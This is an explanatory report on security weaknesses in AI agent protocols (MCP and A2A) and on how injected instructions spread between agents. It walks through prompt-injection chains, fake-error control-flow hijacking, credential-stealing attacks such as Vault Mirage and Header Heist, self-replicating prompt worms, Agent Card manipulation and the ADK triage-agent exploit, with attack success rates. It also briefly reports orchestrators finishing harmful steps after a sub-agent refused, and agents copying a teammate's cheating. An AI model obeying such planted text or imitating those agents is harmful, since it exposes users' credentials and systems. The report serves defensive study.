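*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) explains why neither the host nor the server checks the address. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that has no official standing. The host trusts the server to limit what its tools can do, and the server trusts the host to send vetted arguments. But a model produced those arguments, possibly after reading planted text.

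Attackers can bypass a list of blocked addresses. With DNS rebinding, a domain name resolves to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects a moment later. A permitted website can also redirect the server to a blocked address. Mohiuddin recommends checking the actual IP address at the moment of connection and refusing redirects by default. He also recommends having the operating system or container restrict outgoing traffic, so that one bug in the server's code doesn't expose the internal network.

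Even a server that checks addresses can miss a blocked address written in another form. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes this flaw in version 3.0.1 of a server called auth-fetch-mcp. The server blocked requests to 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself. But if an attacker wrote that address in a mixed IPv6 form, the URL parser converted it to hexadecimal, and the check no longer recognised it.

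### Five fixes and "protocol pivoting"

By early October, five organisations had fixed flaws that Mohiuddin reported, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Google's case has the most complete public record. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10. It affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. The toolbox sanitized user-controlled parameters, but it followed redirects freely and never checked the destination IP address. A crafted path could therefore send it from a permitted service to an internal one. Google added lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and protection against DNS rebinding.

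JPMorgan Chase's flaw was in a server that searches documentation. One of its tools checked domains against a list of permitted ones, but a second tool fetched any URL it received. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's URL, so the flaw arose in the bank's version. Mohiuddin rates the flaw as medium severity, and the bank has deployed a fix.

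Weaviate, a database company, now restricts its Google module to Google's API hosts. In France, the flaw was in the official server for the national open-data platform, run by the government's digital directorate, DINUM. That server fetched URLs supplied by other parties. The city government of Tangerang, Indonesia, fixed its server too. As of 6 October 2026, Mohiuddin's findings on five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, were still open. Outside Google's case, most of these details come from Mohiuddin himself.

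Mohiuddin has a larger argument, which he calls protocol pivoting. An attacker gets in through one protocol and uses the trust between protocols to reach abilities that only another one offers. His draft describes a chain in four steps:

1. An instruction enters content that an agent reads.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust.
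4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The chain can also run from an A2A task to an MCP call. In the invoice example, suppose the white line contains a link to "the full invoice" that leads to a machine inside the payments firm's network. The reader agent includes the link in its summary, and the orchestrator copies it into the payment request. The payments agent receives the request from an authenticated customer and passes the link to its own MCP tool for fetching documents. That tool's server then sends a request to the internal machine.

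The supplier has no connection with the payments firm. The MCP server can verify that the call came from the payments agent, and the payments agent can verify that the task came from the company, but neither can identify who wrote the link. The company can't foresee the danger either, because A2A hides the payments agent's tools from its clients. The last server could still stop the attack by checking where the link leads, even without a record of the link's history.

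The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) presents another path from A2A to MCP, in which a malicious agent impersonates another agent to inject capabilities. It describes protocol pivoting as "a new attack class" and argues that existing defences fail because each protocol's security model is designed as if that protocol operated alone.

Bishop Fox, a security-testing firm, sees less that is new. Its blog post *Otto Support* describes SSRF in MCP servers as one of several "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". The post is about the flaw in a single server, whereas the preprint is about the chain across protocols, so they could both be right. On the flaw itself, Bishop Fox has the better case, because the record for Google's toolbox lists the flaw under CWE-918, the general category for SSRF, and the fixes are standard.

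Mohiuddin's best evidence is that the mistake recurs. In May 2026 he argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. The five fixes fit that prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that developers often make this mistake in any software that fetches URLs. Deciding between the two would require knowing how many MCP servers he examined and how often similar software of other kinds has the same flaw.

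There is less evidence for the full chain. The Google, JPMorgan and Weaviate fixes each deal with a request from one MCP server, with no A2A step. Mohiuddin's draft leaves defences across protocols for further analysis, and he had tested his scanner, mcp-safeguard, only on servers built to contain the flaws. For now, protocol pivoting is a plausible route to a familiar bug. The attacker no longer needs to contact the vulnerable server, because agents can pass it a sentence from a document.

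### The MCP revision of July 2026

Besides removing sessions, the July version of MCP tightened the rules on authorization, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) notes. Nik Kale, who builds agent systems with MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Posts on the blog of the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, support both views. Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) says that the revision changes what the protocol is responsible for, while Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) describes it as turning past lessons into "non-negotiable requirements".

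Going through the duties one at a time gives a mixed answer.

| Security duty | Before the revision | Since the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Link one call to the next | The protocol provided a session identifier | The server's developer creates and checks a handle |
| Check that a login token is meant for this server | Required of the server | Required of the server |
| Check which authorization server sent a response | Not required | Required of the client |
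| Prompt the user only while handling a client's request | Recommended to the server | Required of the server |
| Check that a request's new routing headers match its body | No such headers | Required of the server |
| Check where a URL leads | Left to the server's code | Left to the server's code |

Only the first duty clearly moved from the protocol to developers. The protocol now has stricter rules on several others, though developers still have to implement them. For example, the check on authorization servers guards against mix-up attacks, in which a client confuses one login service with another. MCP clients are more exposed to these attacks than most clients because they deal with many servers. The check on login tokens isn't new. WorkOS, which sells login software, says the matching requirement that clients name the intended server when requesting a token dates from June 2025.

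That date also undermines the claim in Mohiuddin's draft that MCP has no binding security requirements. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security page contains several, but developers have to follow them only if they add authorization. A draft MCP specification makes authorization optional, and WorkOS describes the July version the same way. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), summarising a report by the security company Akamai, states instead that the revision mandates OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting access.

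This exception matters for Kale's strongest example, the handle. Unlike a session identifier, a handle sits in the model's context, where planted text can reach it. Kale warns that an attacker who reads or inserts a handle holds a valid credential, which is true if the server accepts a handle from anyone. If the server ties each handle to the user who received it, it will reject both a handle the attacker stole and one the attacker planted in someone else's conversation. A server without authorization can't do this because it can't identify the caller. Tying handles to users also doesn't stop planted text from persuading a user's own agent to misuse one.

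The client now holds other state. When a server needs an answer in the middle of a call, it sends the client a question along with its working state, and the client returns both the answer and the state. In the announcement's example, the server asks whether to delete three files, and the state is a list of those files in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. A compromised client could swap the file names after the user agrees. The server's developer has to prevent this, for instance by signing the state. Akamai warns about this kind of tampering. Planted text alone would have trouble causing it, because the client returns the state without involving the model.

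Removing the opening handshake also had a mixed effect. Mohiuddin had found that some servers listed their tools before the handshake was complete, which could bypass the access checks run during it. His June draft told servers to refuse tool calls until the handshake was over. The handshake was removed weeks later, so it can no longer be skipped, but servers now have to apply their access checks to every request.

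Some of the new risk comes from new features rather than from duties moving. MCP Apps let a server supply an interactive page that appears inside the AI application. Kale points out that an attacker could store a script through a tool and have it run when another user opens the page. The host must display the page in a sandbox, and any action from the page goes through the same consent process as a direct tool call.

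"Developers" also includes the people who maintain official libraries. Many agent builders rely on these libraries, so a mistake in one affects everyone who uses it. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious server could redirect the login exchange in the official Python library and steal credentials. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, but an agent remains exposed until its operator installs one of them.

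## How do injected instructions spread through messages between agents?

The reader agent in the invoice system has little power, but its messages can carry planted text to the orchestrator, which has more. The planted text may take the form of a fake fault:

1. The reader agent extracts the text of the PDF. This time the white line claims that the invoice will not load in full until someone updates the supplier's bank account.
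2. The reader agent reports the problem to the orchestrator in its own words.
3. The harness adds the report to the orchestrator's context as a reply from a teammate. Nothing in it shows which words came from the PDF.
4. The orchestrator has an invoice to pay and an obstacle in the way, so it updates the account and tells the reader agent to try again.

The reader agent accurately reported what looked like an error, which is normally what its operator wants. But the orchestrator now receives the text as a finding from an agent it works with, rather than as text from an unknown source.

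When agents pass on a request in their own words, they can also leave out details that would have looked suspicious. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) staged an example in which a user asks a team of web-browsing agents to answer an email and look at the link in it. The link leads to an imitation of Amazon's sign-in page on another domain. The agent handling the email asks the shopping agent to check a product link. The shopping agent sees a sign-in form and asks a third agent, the only one with access to the user's passwords, to fill in the Amazon login. By then the request no longer mentions the email, and the third agent submits the password.

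### Content and coordination metadata

Messages between agents consist of content, which is the material they are working on, and coordination metadata, such as status reports, error messages and progress notes. The attack in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) relies on this distinction. An invoice total affects the orchestrator's information about an invoice, while a report that a step has failed affects which agent the orchestrator calls next and what it requests.

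In most software, the author of a document can't write the error messages about it. If a program fails to open a PDF, the operating system or a code library returns an error code, and the program uses that code to choose its next step. In an agent system, the agent that reads the document may then write the error report in plain English, so the document's author can influence what the report says. The orchestrator uses that report to decide what to do next, so an attacker who wrote the document can influence the decision. Security researchers call this control-flow hijacking, a term first used for attacks that make a program jump to instructions it wasn't supposed to run at that point.

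An orchestrator can't ignore such reports, because much of its job is handling failures. Ordinary code could supply some of them, since the harness can detect whether a tool call returned an error, and A2A has a fixed list of task states. But a state such as "input required" is of little use without a free-text explanation of what is missing.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes hijacking from message injection and propagation. Message injection gives text the status of an instruction, propagation affects what the recipients retain, and hijacking changes which component gets to act. Investigators therefore need a record of both where the text went and the decisions that gave each agent its job. A log of the messages alone could show that a sentence reached the orchestrator, but not why the orchestrator then called the payments agent.

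*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a technique in which an agent's output copies the format of system-level messages so that the receiving agent trusts it more. In another, planted instructions make the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent, for example by giving a task with legal requirements to a coding agent that has no compliance checks.

### From a web page to running code

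In Triedman and colleagues' threat model, the user and all the agents are honest. The attacker controls only something the system will read while it works, such as a web page or a file. The attacker aims to make the system run the attacker's code on the user's machine or send out private data from the agents' container.

The attacked systems were built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and ran on models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. One agent reads files or web pages and another can run code, so the attack has to get from the first to the second. Its route depends on the topology, the pattern of which agents communicate with which. AutoGen offers several topologies. In Magentic-One, a lead agent called the orchestrator writes a plan, tracks progress and assigns each step. In Selector, a model reads the conversation so far and picks the next agent.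 In both cases, the attacker can leave the routing to the system. The malicious page imitates an error that running some code would supposedly fix, the reading agent reports the error, and the system selects the agent that can run code.

Attacks from a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average across models, depending on the system. These averages are rough, because most are lower than the plain means of the per-model results listed with them. With GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the attacker's code in every trial.

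Earlier prompt injection attacks almost never succeeded on the same systems, which is good evidence that resistance to those attacks doesn't carry over to hijacking. It is weaker evidence that having several agents caused the difference, because the hijacking text is also worded differently, and a fake error might have fooled a single agent too.

In some of Triedman and colleagues' runs, a sub-agent refused to take part, but the system ran the code anyway. This is probably because the orchestrator receives a refusal as an ordinary status report. An orchestrator built to recover from failures will try to finish the step another way, perhaps by rewording the request or choosing another agent. Developers who want a refusal to stop the whole task have to program that rule into the harness.

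In July 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits released a separate collection of working demonstrations of the same class of attack with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*. In the firm's example, a research assistant retrieves a malicious web page, after which the attacker can run code on the user's machine.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Triedman and colleagues' experiment on models released in 2026. The closest study, by Malla and Siby, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all four.

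Malla and Siby made the matched comparison that Yang and colleagues found missing from most of the field, giving the same task, model, tools and browser either to one agent or to a team of seven. They ran the password theft described above, which they call Vault Mirage, and a second attack, Header Heist, which is closer to Triedman and colleagues' work. In Header Heist, a shopping agent hits a checkout error and hands the problem to a research agent, which finds a forum post planted by the attacker with a supposed fix. A third agent follows the fix by saving the user's live session data to a file and uploading it to the attacker's site.

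| Model | Vault Mirage, one agent | Vault Mirage, team | Header Heist, one agent | Header Heist, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Each figure is the attack's success rate over 36 runs. Three of the models revealed the password almost every time, alone or in a team, so the loss of context between agents can't be the main cause for them. GPT-5.4 usually resisted alone and usually failed in a team. In Header Heist, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the largest gap between working alone and in a team. Its file-handling agent had returned control once before uploading the data, and by then it no longer had the earlier context showing that the file was sensitive.

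GPT-5.2 looks safer in a team, but mostly because of a mistake that would also have stopped legitimate work. Malla and Siby read the logs of failed attacks on the GPT teams and found that in 22 of 26 cases an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool for the job.

The table pools three conditions, one of which added extra safety instructions to every agent's prompt. Those instructions reduced Header Heist's success rate to zero for the Claude Sonnet 4.6 team, so without them the attack must have succeeded almost nine times in ten. They barely helped the GPT-5.2 team. Across both set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of Header Heist runs, but the attack succeeded in 32%, so in at least a quarter of the runs the user was warned and still lost the session data.

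The user in Header Heist had told the agents to look online for fixes and apply them, so an agent that followed the forum post was partly following the user's instructions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often newer models would act on a fake error that nobody had asked them to fix.

The third attack, Telephone Loop, works only on teams of agents because it relies entirely on delegation. A malicious review site asks the visiting agent for its role and requires it to bring in a second agent. A second site then tells that agent to delegate a made-up task back to the first agent, which it identifies by role. CrewAI, the framework used here, keeps each delegation open until the other agent answers, so the circular request leaves one call unanswered and the run crashes. This happened in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6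 never reached the second site, though it told the first site its role in every run without the extra safety instructions.

### One agent sets off another in a Google repository

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), an August report for Pillar Security, describes a weakness in Google's public repository for its Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents. An outsider could use one AI agent in the repository to start another that outsiders had no permission to use.

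Anyone could submit a proposed code change, known as a pull request, to the repository. A triage agent read incoming pull requests and could label or comment on them. A second, more powerful agent reviewed code and handled other requests, but only for people with some standing in the project. They called it by starting a comment with its name, and the software checked who had posted the comment.

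The triage agent posted from an ordinary user account, adk-bot, which had collaborator status, so its comments passed the check. Lisichkin wrote a pull request containing an instruction to call the second agent. At first the triage agent ignored the instruction, apparently because its prompt required it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then presented the call as a routine step under those guidelines. The triage agent posted the comment, and the second agent started work on a request that an outsider had written.

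This took place in a replica, with one of Lisichkin's accounts standing in for adk-bot. Pillar Security calls it the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. The configuration was real, but the report describes no successful attack of this kind on the live repository. The closest case it describes is an earlier test in which another researcher made the live triage agent post a harmless marker.

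An attacker could have used the second agent to steal a token that allowed editing other people's comments and approving pull requests. The token would have let the attacker forge the record of a review, but a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code. Google declined to pay a reward because of that remaining step, though it hardened the repository.

Soon after the first discovery, the repository gained new workflows with the same flaw. One agent analysed issues submitted by anyone, and a second wrote fixes when a collaborator asked for them. The first agent could post that request as adk-bot. This time the second agent's environment contained long-lived credentials, and planted text could have led the agent to send them to an attacker. Google had removed the affected workflows by 2 July and confirmed a fix on 21 July.

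Each permission in the first design looks reasonable on its own. The design failed because it checked who posted a comment but not where the comment's text came from. Signing the comments would not have helped, because adk-bot really did post them. Lisichkin recommends giving agents their own narrow identities instead of user accounts, and separating privilege levels with a control that prompt injection can't forge. In the invoice system, phoning the supplier before changing a bank account would be such a control.

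### Instructions that copy themselves

Planted text is often gradually lost as agents summarise it. A self-replicating prompt counters this by telling each agent to copy the prompt into its next message, so every agent that obeys becomes a new source. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with establishing that such prompts could spread through generative AI applications. Prompt Infection (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) then showed that they could also spread through messages sent directly between models. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes Agent Smith (Gu and colleagues, 2024), in which an image carries the attack and spreads through the memory and interactions of agents that can process images.

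A worm also has to outlast the conversation it arrives in. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the infected agent writes the payload into its most trusted configuration file. When the agent restarts, the framework loads that file into the system prompt, and the agent carries out the payload and passes it to new peers. One route is a shared chat channel, where an infected agent recommends a poisoned add-on to agents that have just joined. Installing the add-on copies text from a moderately trusted file into the most trusted one, so the instruction gains authority as it spreads.

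*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, whereas traditional data integrity models focus mostly on who can write to a file.

A rough calculation borrowed from epidemiology shows what decides whether a prompt spreads. If an infected agent contacts c others, and each of them obeys and repeats the prompt with probability p, the average number of new infections per agent is

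R = c × p.

If each infected agent contacts ten others and has a 5% chance of infecting each one, it infects 0.5 agents on average (R = 0.5), and the outbreak tends to die out. At 20%, R is 2, and one infected agent leads to about eight new infections in the third round, if that many uninfected agents remain. A model that resists most of the time may therefore be safe in a small system but not in a large one.

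Bad behaviour might also spread without an attacker, for example if an agent sees a teammate get away with cheating on a task and copies it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study of agents in a live laboratory, in which unsafe practices passed from one agent to another.

### Topology and the spread of an attack

In the calculation above, topology sets the number of contacts. More contacts should help a self-replicating prompt, but they can hinder an attacker who wants to deceive a group with one false message. *MESA* (2026) corrupted individual channels in systems with six different topologies. In a customer service task, the attack's average success rate was about 35% when the agents formed a chain and 10% when they formed a mesh, in which agents have many links to each other. Unlike an agent in a chain, which has only one source, an agent in a mesh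 can get the correct information by another path.

The success rate also depended on the task. When agents debated a question they had all seen, the average reached only 7%. In the customer service task, each agent held different facts, so a supervisor misled about one fact could not easily notice. Most working systems are probably closer to the customer service task, since dividing up the information is often the reason for having several agents. The invoice system is one example, because only the reader agent sees the PDF.

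An attacker's position can matter more than the number of links between agents. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) placed one malicious agent in groups of six and measured the attack's success rate after ten rounds of discussion, across six model families. The average was 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star, where all messages pass through one agent. It was 33% when every agent could talk to every other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of the star. An orchestrator usually occupies the centre, but control-flow hijacking gives an attacker at the edge, such as the supplier, some of the influence of an attacker at the centre.

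An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIArena*, warn against judging a system by its topology alone. They tried an attack that spreads contagious prompts on systems with various combinations of topology and agent roles. With the topology held fixed, the attack almost always succeeded with one set of roles and largely failed with another. They also propose a measure of how far attacks travel, the Propagation Vulnerability Index:

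PVI = Σᵢ (Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ) × ASRᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the shortest distance from malicious agent i to the system's final answer, and ASRᵢ is the success rate of attacks from that agent. The index is an average of these rates that gives more weight to distant agents. Suppose three agents are one, two and three steps from the answer, and attacks from them succeed 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The plain average is 33%, but the index is 25% because attacks from the more distant agents mostly fail. If the rates were reversed, the index would be 42%.

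*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs and found none that was safest everywhere. The attacker is a user who openly asks for something harmful, so the results concern refusals more than injected instructions. In a set of browser tasks, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful requests. The rate rose to 38% when an orchestrator divided the work between two specialists, who saw only small, innocent-looking steps. It fell to 5% when the orchestrator passed everything to one executor. With GPT-5.4, the arrangement of agents made little difference, so findings about it from GPT-4o and its contemporaries may not hold for current models.

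## What does the Agent2Agent protocol leave unprotected?

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) omits some necessary checks, which leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit without breaking any of its rules. Most of the attacks described so far, by contrast, need a model that follows planted text. In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues listed eleven of these gaps in version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification.

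The threat model assumes that every party meets all the requirements and recommendations in the specification and switches on every optional safeguard, including signatures on Agent Cards. The attacker is one of these parties, acting as a client, a remote agent or an agent in the middle of a chain. It has valid credentials and can't break encryption. A developer who follows the specification exactly would still be exposed to this attacker, though one who adds further checks might not be.

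Their method, A2ABREAK, has three stages:

1. Claude models convert the specification's prose into 929 formal statements, in one pass for data definitions and another for rules about behaviour. A further step checks each statement against the source.
2. The 283 statements that describe a change of state go into a finite-state machine, a map of every condition an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. Without duplicates, the map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
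3. A model searches the map for attacks. A second step tries to refute each one by replaying it and looking for any rule that would stop it, and three of the researchers review whatever survives.

Each finding has three parts, written (π, ρ, φ). Here π is a path through the map that a compliant party can take, ρ is a security goal in the specification that the path violates, and φ is the missing mechanism that would have prevented the violation.

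### Contexts without an owner

Under the specification, a task belongs to the client that created it, and servers must check who may access it. Contexts, the conversations that a contextId identifies, have no owner and no such rule. Suppose the payments firm in the invoice example also has a dishonest customer:

1. The orchestrator has arranged several payments under contextId X, and the payments agent keeps the history.
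2. The dishonest customer logs in with its own credentials and sends a message with contextId X and no task ID. The specification explicitly allows clients to start a new task in an existing conversation this way.
3. The payments agent's server checks only that the contextId and task ID belong together. With no task ID there is nothing to compare, so it opens a new task in X.
4. The model answers with the first company's history in its context, so the reply may reveal suppliers, amounts and approvals.
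5. The dishonest customer's message stays in the history, and the model reads it again when the orchestrator sends its next invoice.

The rules on tasks don't prevent this. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client that asks for a list of the tasks in X must receive only those it may see. But the dishonest customer doesn't need the list, because the model has read the history and can repeat it.

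Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each context and reject anyone else with an authorization error, unless the owner has agreed to share it.

The main limit on this attack is that the attacker needs a valid contextId. A long random ID would be impractical to guess, but the specification's section on contexts sets no minimum for how hard an ID must be to guess. It also lets agents accept IDs that clients make up, so a company could use its suppliers' names, which would be easy to guess. IDs can also leak. Ghumare advises developers to label their monitoring data with the contextId, which is useful for tracing faults but exposes the ID to anyone who can read the logs.

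A GitHub user, amit-raut, had already reported the weakness in March 2026 and proposed a change to the official Python library. The change would let a developer supply a function that identifies the caller, and the library would reserve each context for the first caller to use it. An automated review found that the library would lose its record of who owned each context whenever the server restarted, so an attacker could claim someone else's context.

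The human reviewers had a more basic objection. One replied that the protocol doesn't require a context to belong to a single user and that authorization is "entirely up to the agent developer". Another explained that the library never uses a contextId to store or fetch anything. It passes the ID and the caller's authenticated identity to the developer's code, which can then do the check.

The two sides mostly agree about the facts. An agent that uses the contextId to retrieve a conversation needs its own access check, while an agent that ignores the contextId has no conversation to leak through it. LangChain's *A2A JSON-RPC* documentation, for example, maps the contextId to the ID of a stored conversation thread, so safety depends on who is allowed to open that thread. Lotfi and colleagues consider this check missing from the protocol because it is left to developers, whereas the reviewers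 consider leaving it to developers a design choice.

Lotfi and colleagues have the stronger practical case, because a client can't inspect a remote agent's code and so can't tell whether the developer added the check. The second reviewer also reported fixing "a few bad patterns" in the project's own samples, which suggests developers can easily get this wrong.

### Identity lost between agents

Because A2A credentials cover only one hop, when work passes from one agent to a second and then a third, the third knows only the second. This matters most when a task pauses because an agent needs a credential. Suppose the payments firm itself is dishonest and relies on a bank's agent:

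1. A finance manager logs in to the orchestrator and asks it to pay an invoice.
2. The orchestrator delegates the payment to the payments agent using its own credentials. The manager's identity goes no further.
3. The payments agent passes part of the job to the bank's agent, which needs a login and switches its task to "authentication required".
4. The request travels back up the chain without identifying the agent that needs the login, the agents in between or the person they are working for.
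5. The manager sees a request that seems to come from the orchestrator, and obtains the credential. The service that issues it has no information about the chain either.
6. The payments agent keeps the credential and uses it again for its own purposes.

Ghumare explains that credentials should travel outside the chain of agents, over a channel controlled by the agent that needs them, because every agent along the way could read credentials sent in a message. If the manager gives the login directly to the bank's agent, the payments agent never sees it. But the request doesn't identify the bank's agent as the recipient, so the payments agent could direct the manager to a channel that the payments agent controls.

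According to Ghumare, the specification also bars agents from assuming that a credential obtained during a pause applies to later messages on the same task. Reusing the login would arguably break this rule, so the assumption of full compliance may not hold. However, the protocol gives the other parties no way to detect the reuse.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that records the original user and every delegation since. An agent that pauses for authentication would have to include this token in its request. The credential should work for only one recipient and require that recipient to prove it holds a secret key, so an agent in the middle couldn't reuse it. They want this in the protocol because the record is useful only if every agent in the chain passes it on.

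Most of the parts needed to secure agents already exist. An Internet-Draft published by the IETF (2026) describes how to apply OAuth 2.0 and related standards to agents without inventing a new protocol. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) adds that an agent should be able to prove both who created it and what it may do for its current task. A broad credential lets an agent reach far more than a short, narrow task needs.

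### Skills that nobody has verified

A client looking for a new agent relies on the skills listed in each candidate's Agent Card. Each skill consists of an ID, a name, a description and some tags, all written by the agent's owner. The protocol has no way to verify any of them.

A dishonest firm could publish an agent card for an agent that supposedly reconciles accounts. Another company's orchestrator picks the agent from its card, logs in and sends the company's ledger. The agent copies the ledger and returns invented figures. Every step follows the protocol, so nothing triggers an error, and the figures pass to the next agent as finished work.

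Lotfi and colleagues suggest that an independent party examine an agent's skill and sign a statement about it, with an expiry date. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would check the signature against a list of examiners it already trusts. They accept that this wouldn't cover what the agent does at run time. A firm could pass the examination honestly and start copying ledgers the following week, although the examiner's reputation would then be at stake.

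### The other eight weaknesses

The paper lists the remaining eight without walking through an attack on each:

- **Signing keys:** the rules for signed cards don't settle which keys a client should trust.
- **Open streams:** a client may keep receiving updates after losing its access rights.
- **Artifacts sent in pieces:** the protocol has no integrity check for the assembled result.
- **Simultaneous access:** a task can change between the moment a server checks permission and the moment it acts.
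- **Webhook addresses:** an agent may send updates to an address that the client has never shown it controls.
- **Growing authority:** a pause for authentication can leave an agent with wider permissions than the task needed.
- **Circular delegation:** agents can end up waiting for each other indefinitely.
- **No time limit on pauses:** a task waiting for input or a login can wait forever.

Outside A2A, circular delegation has already crashed teams of CrewAI agents. Malla and Siby's Telephone Loop attack caused the crashes by making two agents delegate to each other.

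### How complete is the list?

Over five runs, A2ABREAK produced 17 candidate weaknesses, and the automated check rejected only one. The researchers found that one of the other 16 was a duplicate and four were false alarms, describing problems that existing rules already prevented. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 findings were real, a precision of 73.3%. The automated check was supposed to find those rules but missed them, so much of the reliability comes from the human review.

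Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision P, the share of reported findings that are real, with recall R, the share of real weaknesses that the method finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With a precision of 11/15, A2ABREAK's F1 score is 84.6% only if its recall is 100%, meaning that it missed none of A2A's weaknesses. Nobody has an independent list of those weaknesses to check this against.

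The map of A2A's states and transitions is probably incomplete. Lotfi and colleagues tested the map-building stages of their method on 14 older protocols for which experts had already drawn correct maps. The method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If the A2A map has similar gaps, an attack that depends on a missing transition would not appear in the results.

They wrote formal models of the three findings described above and used software to search the models for violations, rather than attacking a running system. With the protocol's existing protections, the software found an attack in each model. With the proposed fix, it found none. This is good evidence that the gaps follow from the rules as modelled, but it doesn't measure how many working agents have them.

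Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they considered most severe, context injection and identity loss, to the A2A maintainers. The protocol's Technical Steering Committee is working with the researchers on changes. No public version of the specification appears to fix either problem yet.

Some of the software now controls access to tasks more strictly. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* describes a flaw in the official Java library, which used to look up any earlier task a message referred to without checking whether the sender was allowed to read it. An unauthorised caller could therefore find out whether a task existed. The library now checks the sender's permission, but this change doesn't give contexts an owner.

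### Agent Cards as text for a model

An Agent Card can influence an orchestrator before the two agents exchange any messages. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count 14 fields in a version 1.0 card, eight of them required. Four contain ordinary language that a model reads: the agent's name, description, skills and optional provider. The skills field holds the most text because each skill can include sample requests as well as a description. The other ten fields include version numbers, login methods and signatures.

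An attacker can control this text by registering a domain and publishing a card, which is cheap and requires no break-in. The attacker can also compromise a legitimate firm's site and replace its card, which is harder but more dangerous because clients may have already approved that firm.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the possible manipulations into ten attacks with three aims.

| Aim | Attack | What the attacker puts in the card |
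|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice of agent | Indirect injection | A direct command to the orchestrator's model |
| Influence the choice of agent | Ranking manipulation | Superlatives, unsupported figures or flattering comparisons |
| Influence the choice of agent | Evaluator manipulation | Instructions telling a security checker to approve the card |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | Skills that differ from what the agent really does |
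| Misrepresent abilities | Skill chaining | Skills that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination |
| Misrepresent abilities | Out-of-context skills | Skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as cryptocurrency trading by a weather assistant |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Lookalike characters that disguise an instruction |
| Avoid detection | Context pollution | Large amounts of harmless text around an instruction |
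| Avoid detection | URL pivot | An address that leads somewhere unexpected |
| Avoid detection | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details |

In the same GitHub report, amit-raut showed that the Python library sent requests to whatever address a card contained, including addresses inside the client's network. This URL pivot works without persuasive text. Mohiuddin found the same kind of flaw, server-side request forgery, in MCP servers, but here the client makes the forged request. In reply to the GitHub report, a reviewer said that the library can't simply block internal addresses because companies may legitimately run agents there, and that developers must decide which cards to trust.

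### What a signature on a card proves

To sign a card, the publisher first puts it into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and then computes a signature from that text with a private key. The client puts the card into the same standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, whoever holds the private key signed exactly this text.

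Checking the card's signature stops an attack that Ghumare calls shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. The altered text no longer matches the original signature, and the attacker can't produce a valid new one without the firm's private key. Ghumare recommends this check to developers who have time for only one security measure.

A valid signature on an agent card doesn't show who published the card unless the client knows whose key signed it. A card can link to the keys used to check it, and a client that accepts any key from that link will approve an attacker's card signed with the attacker's key. The client has to connect the key to a known organisation by some other route, then decide separately whether to give that organisation any work.

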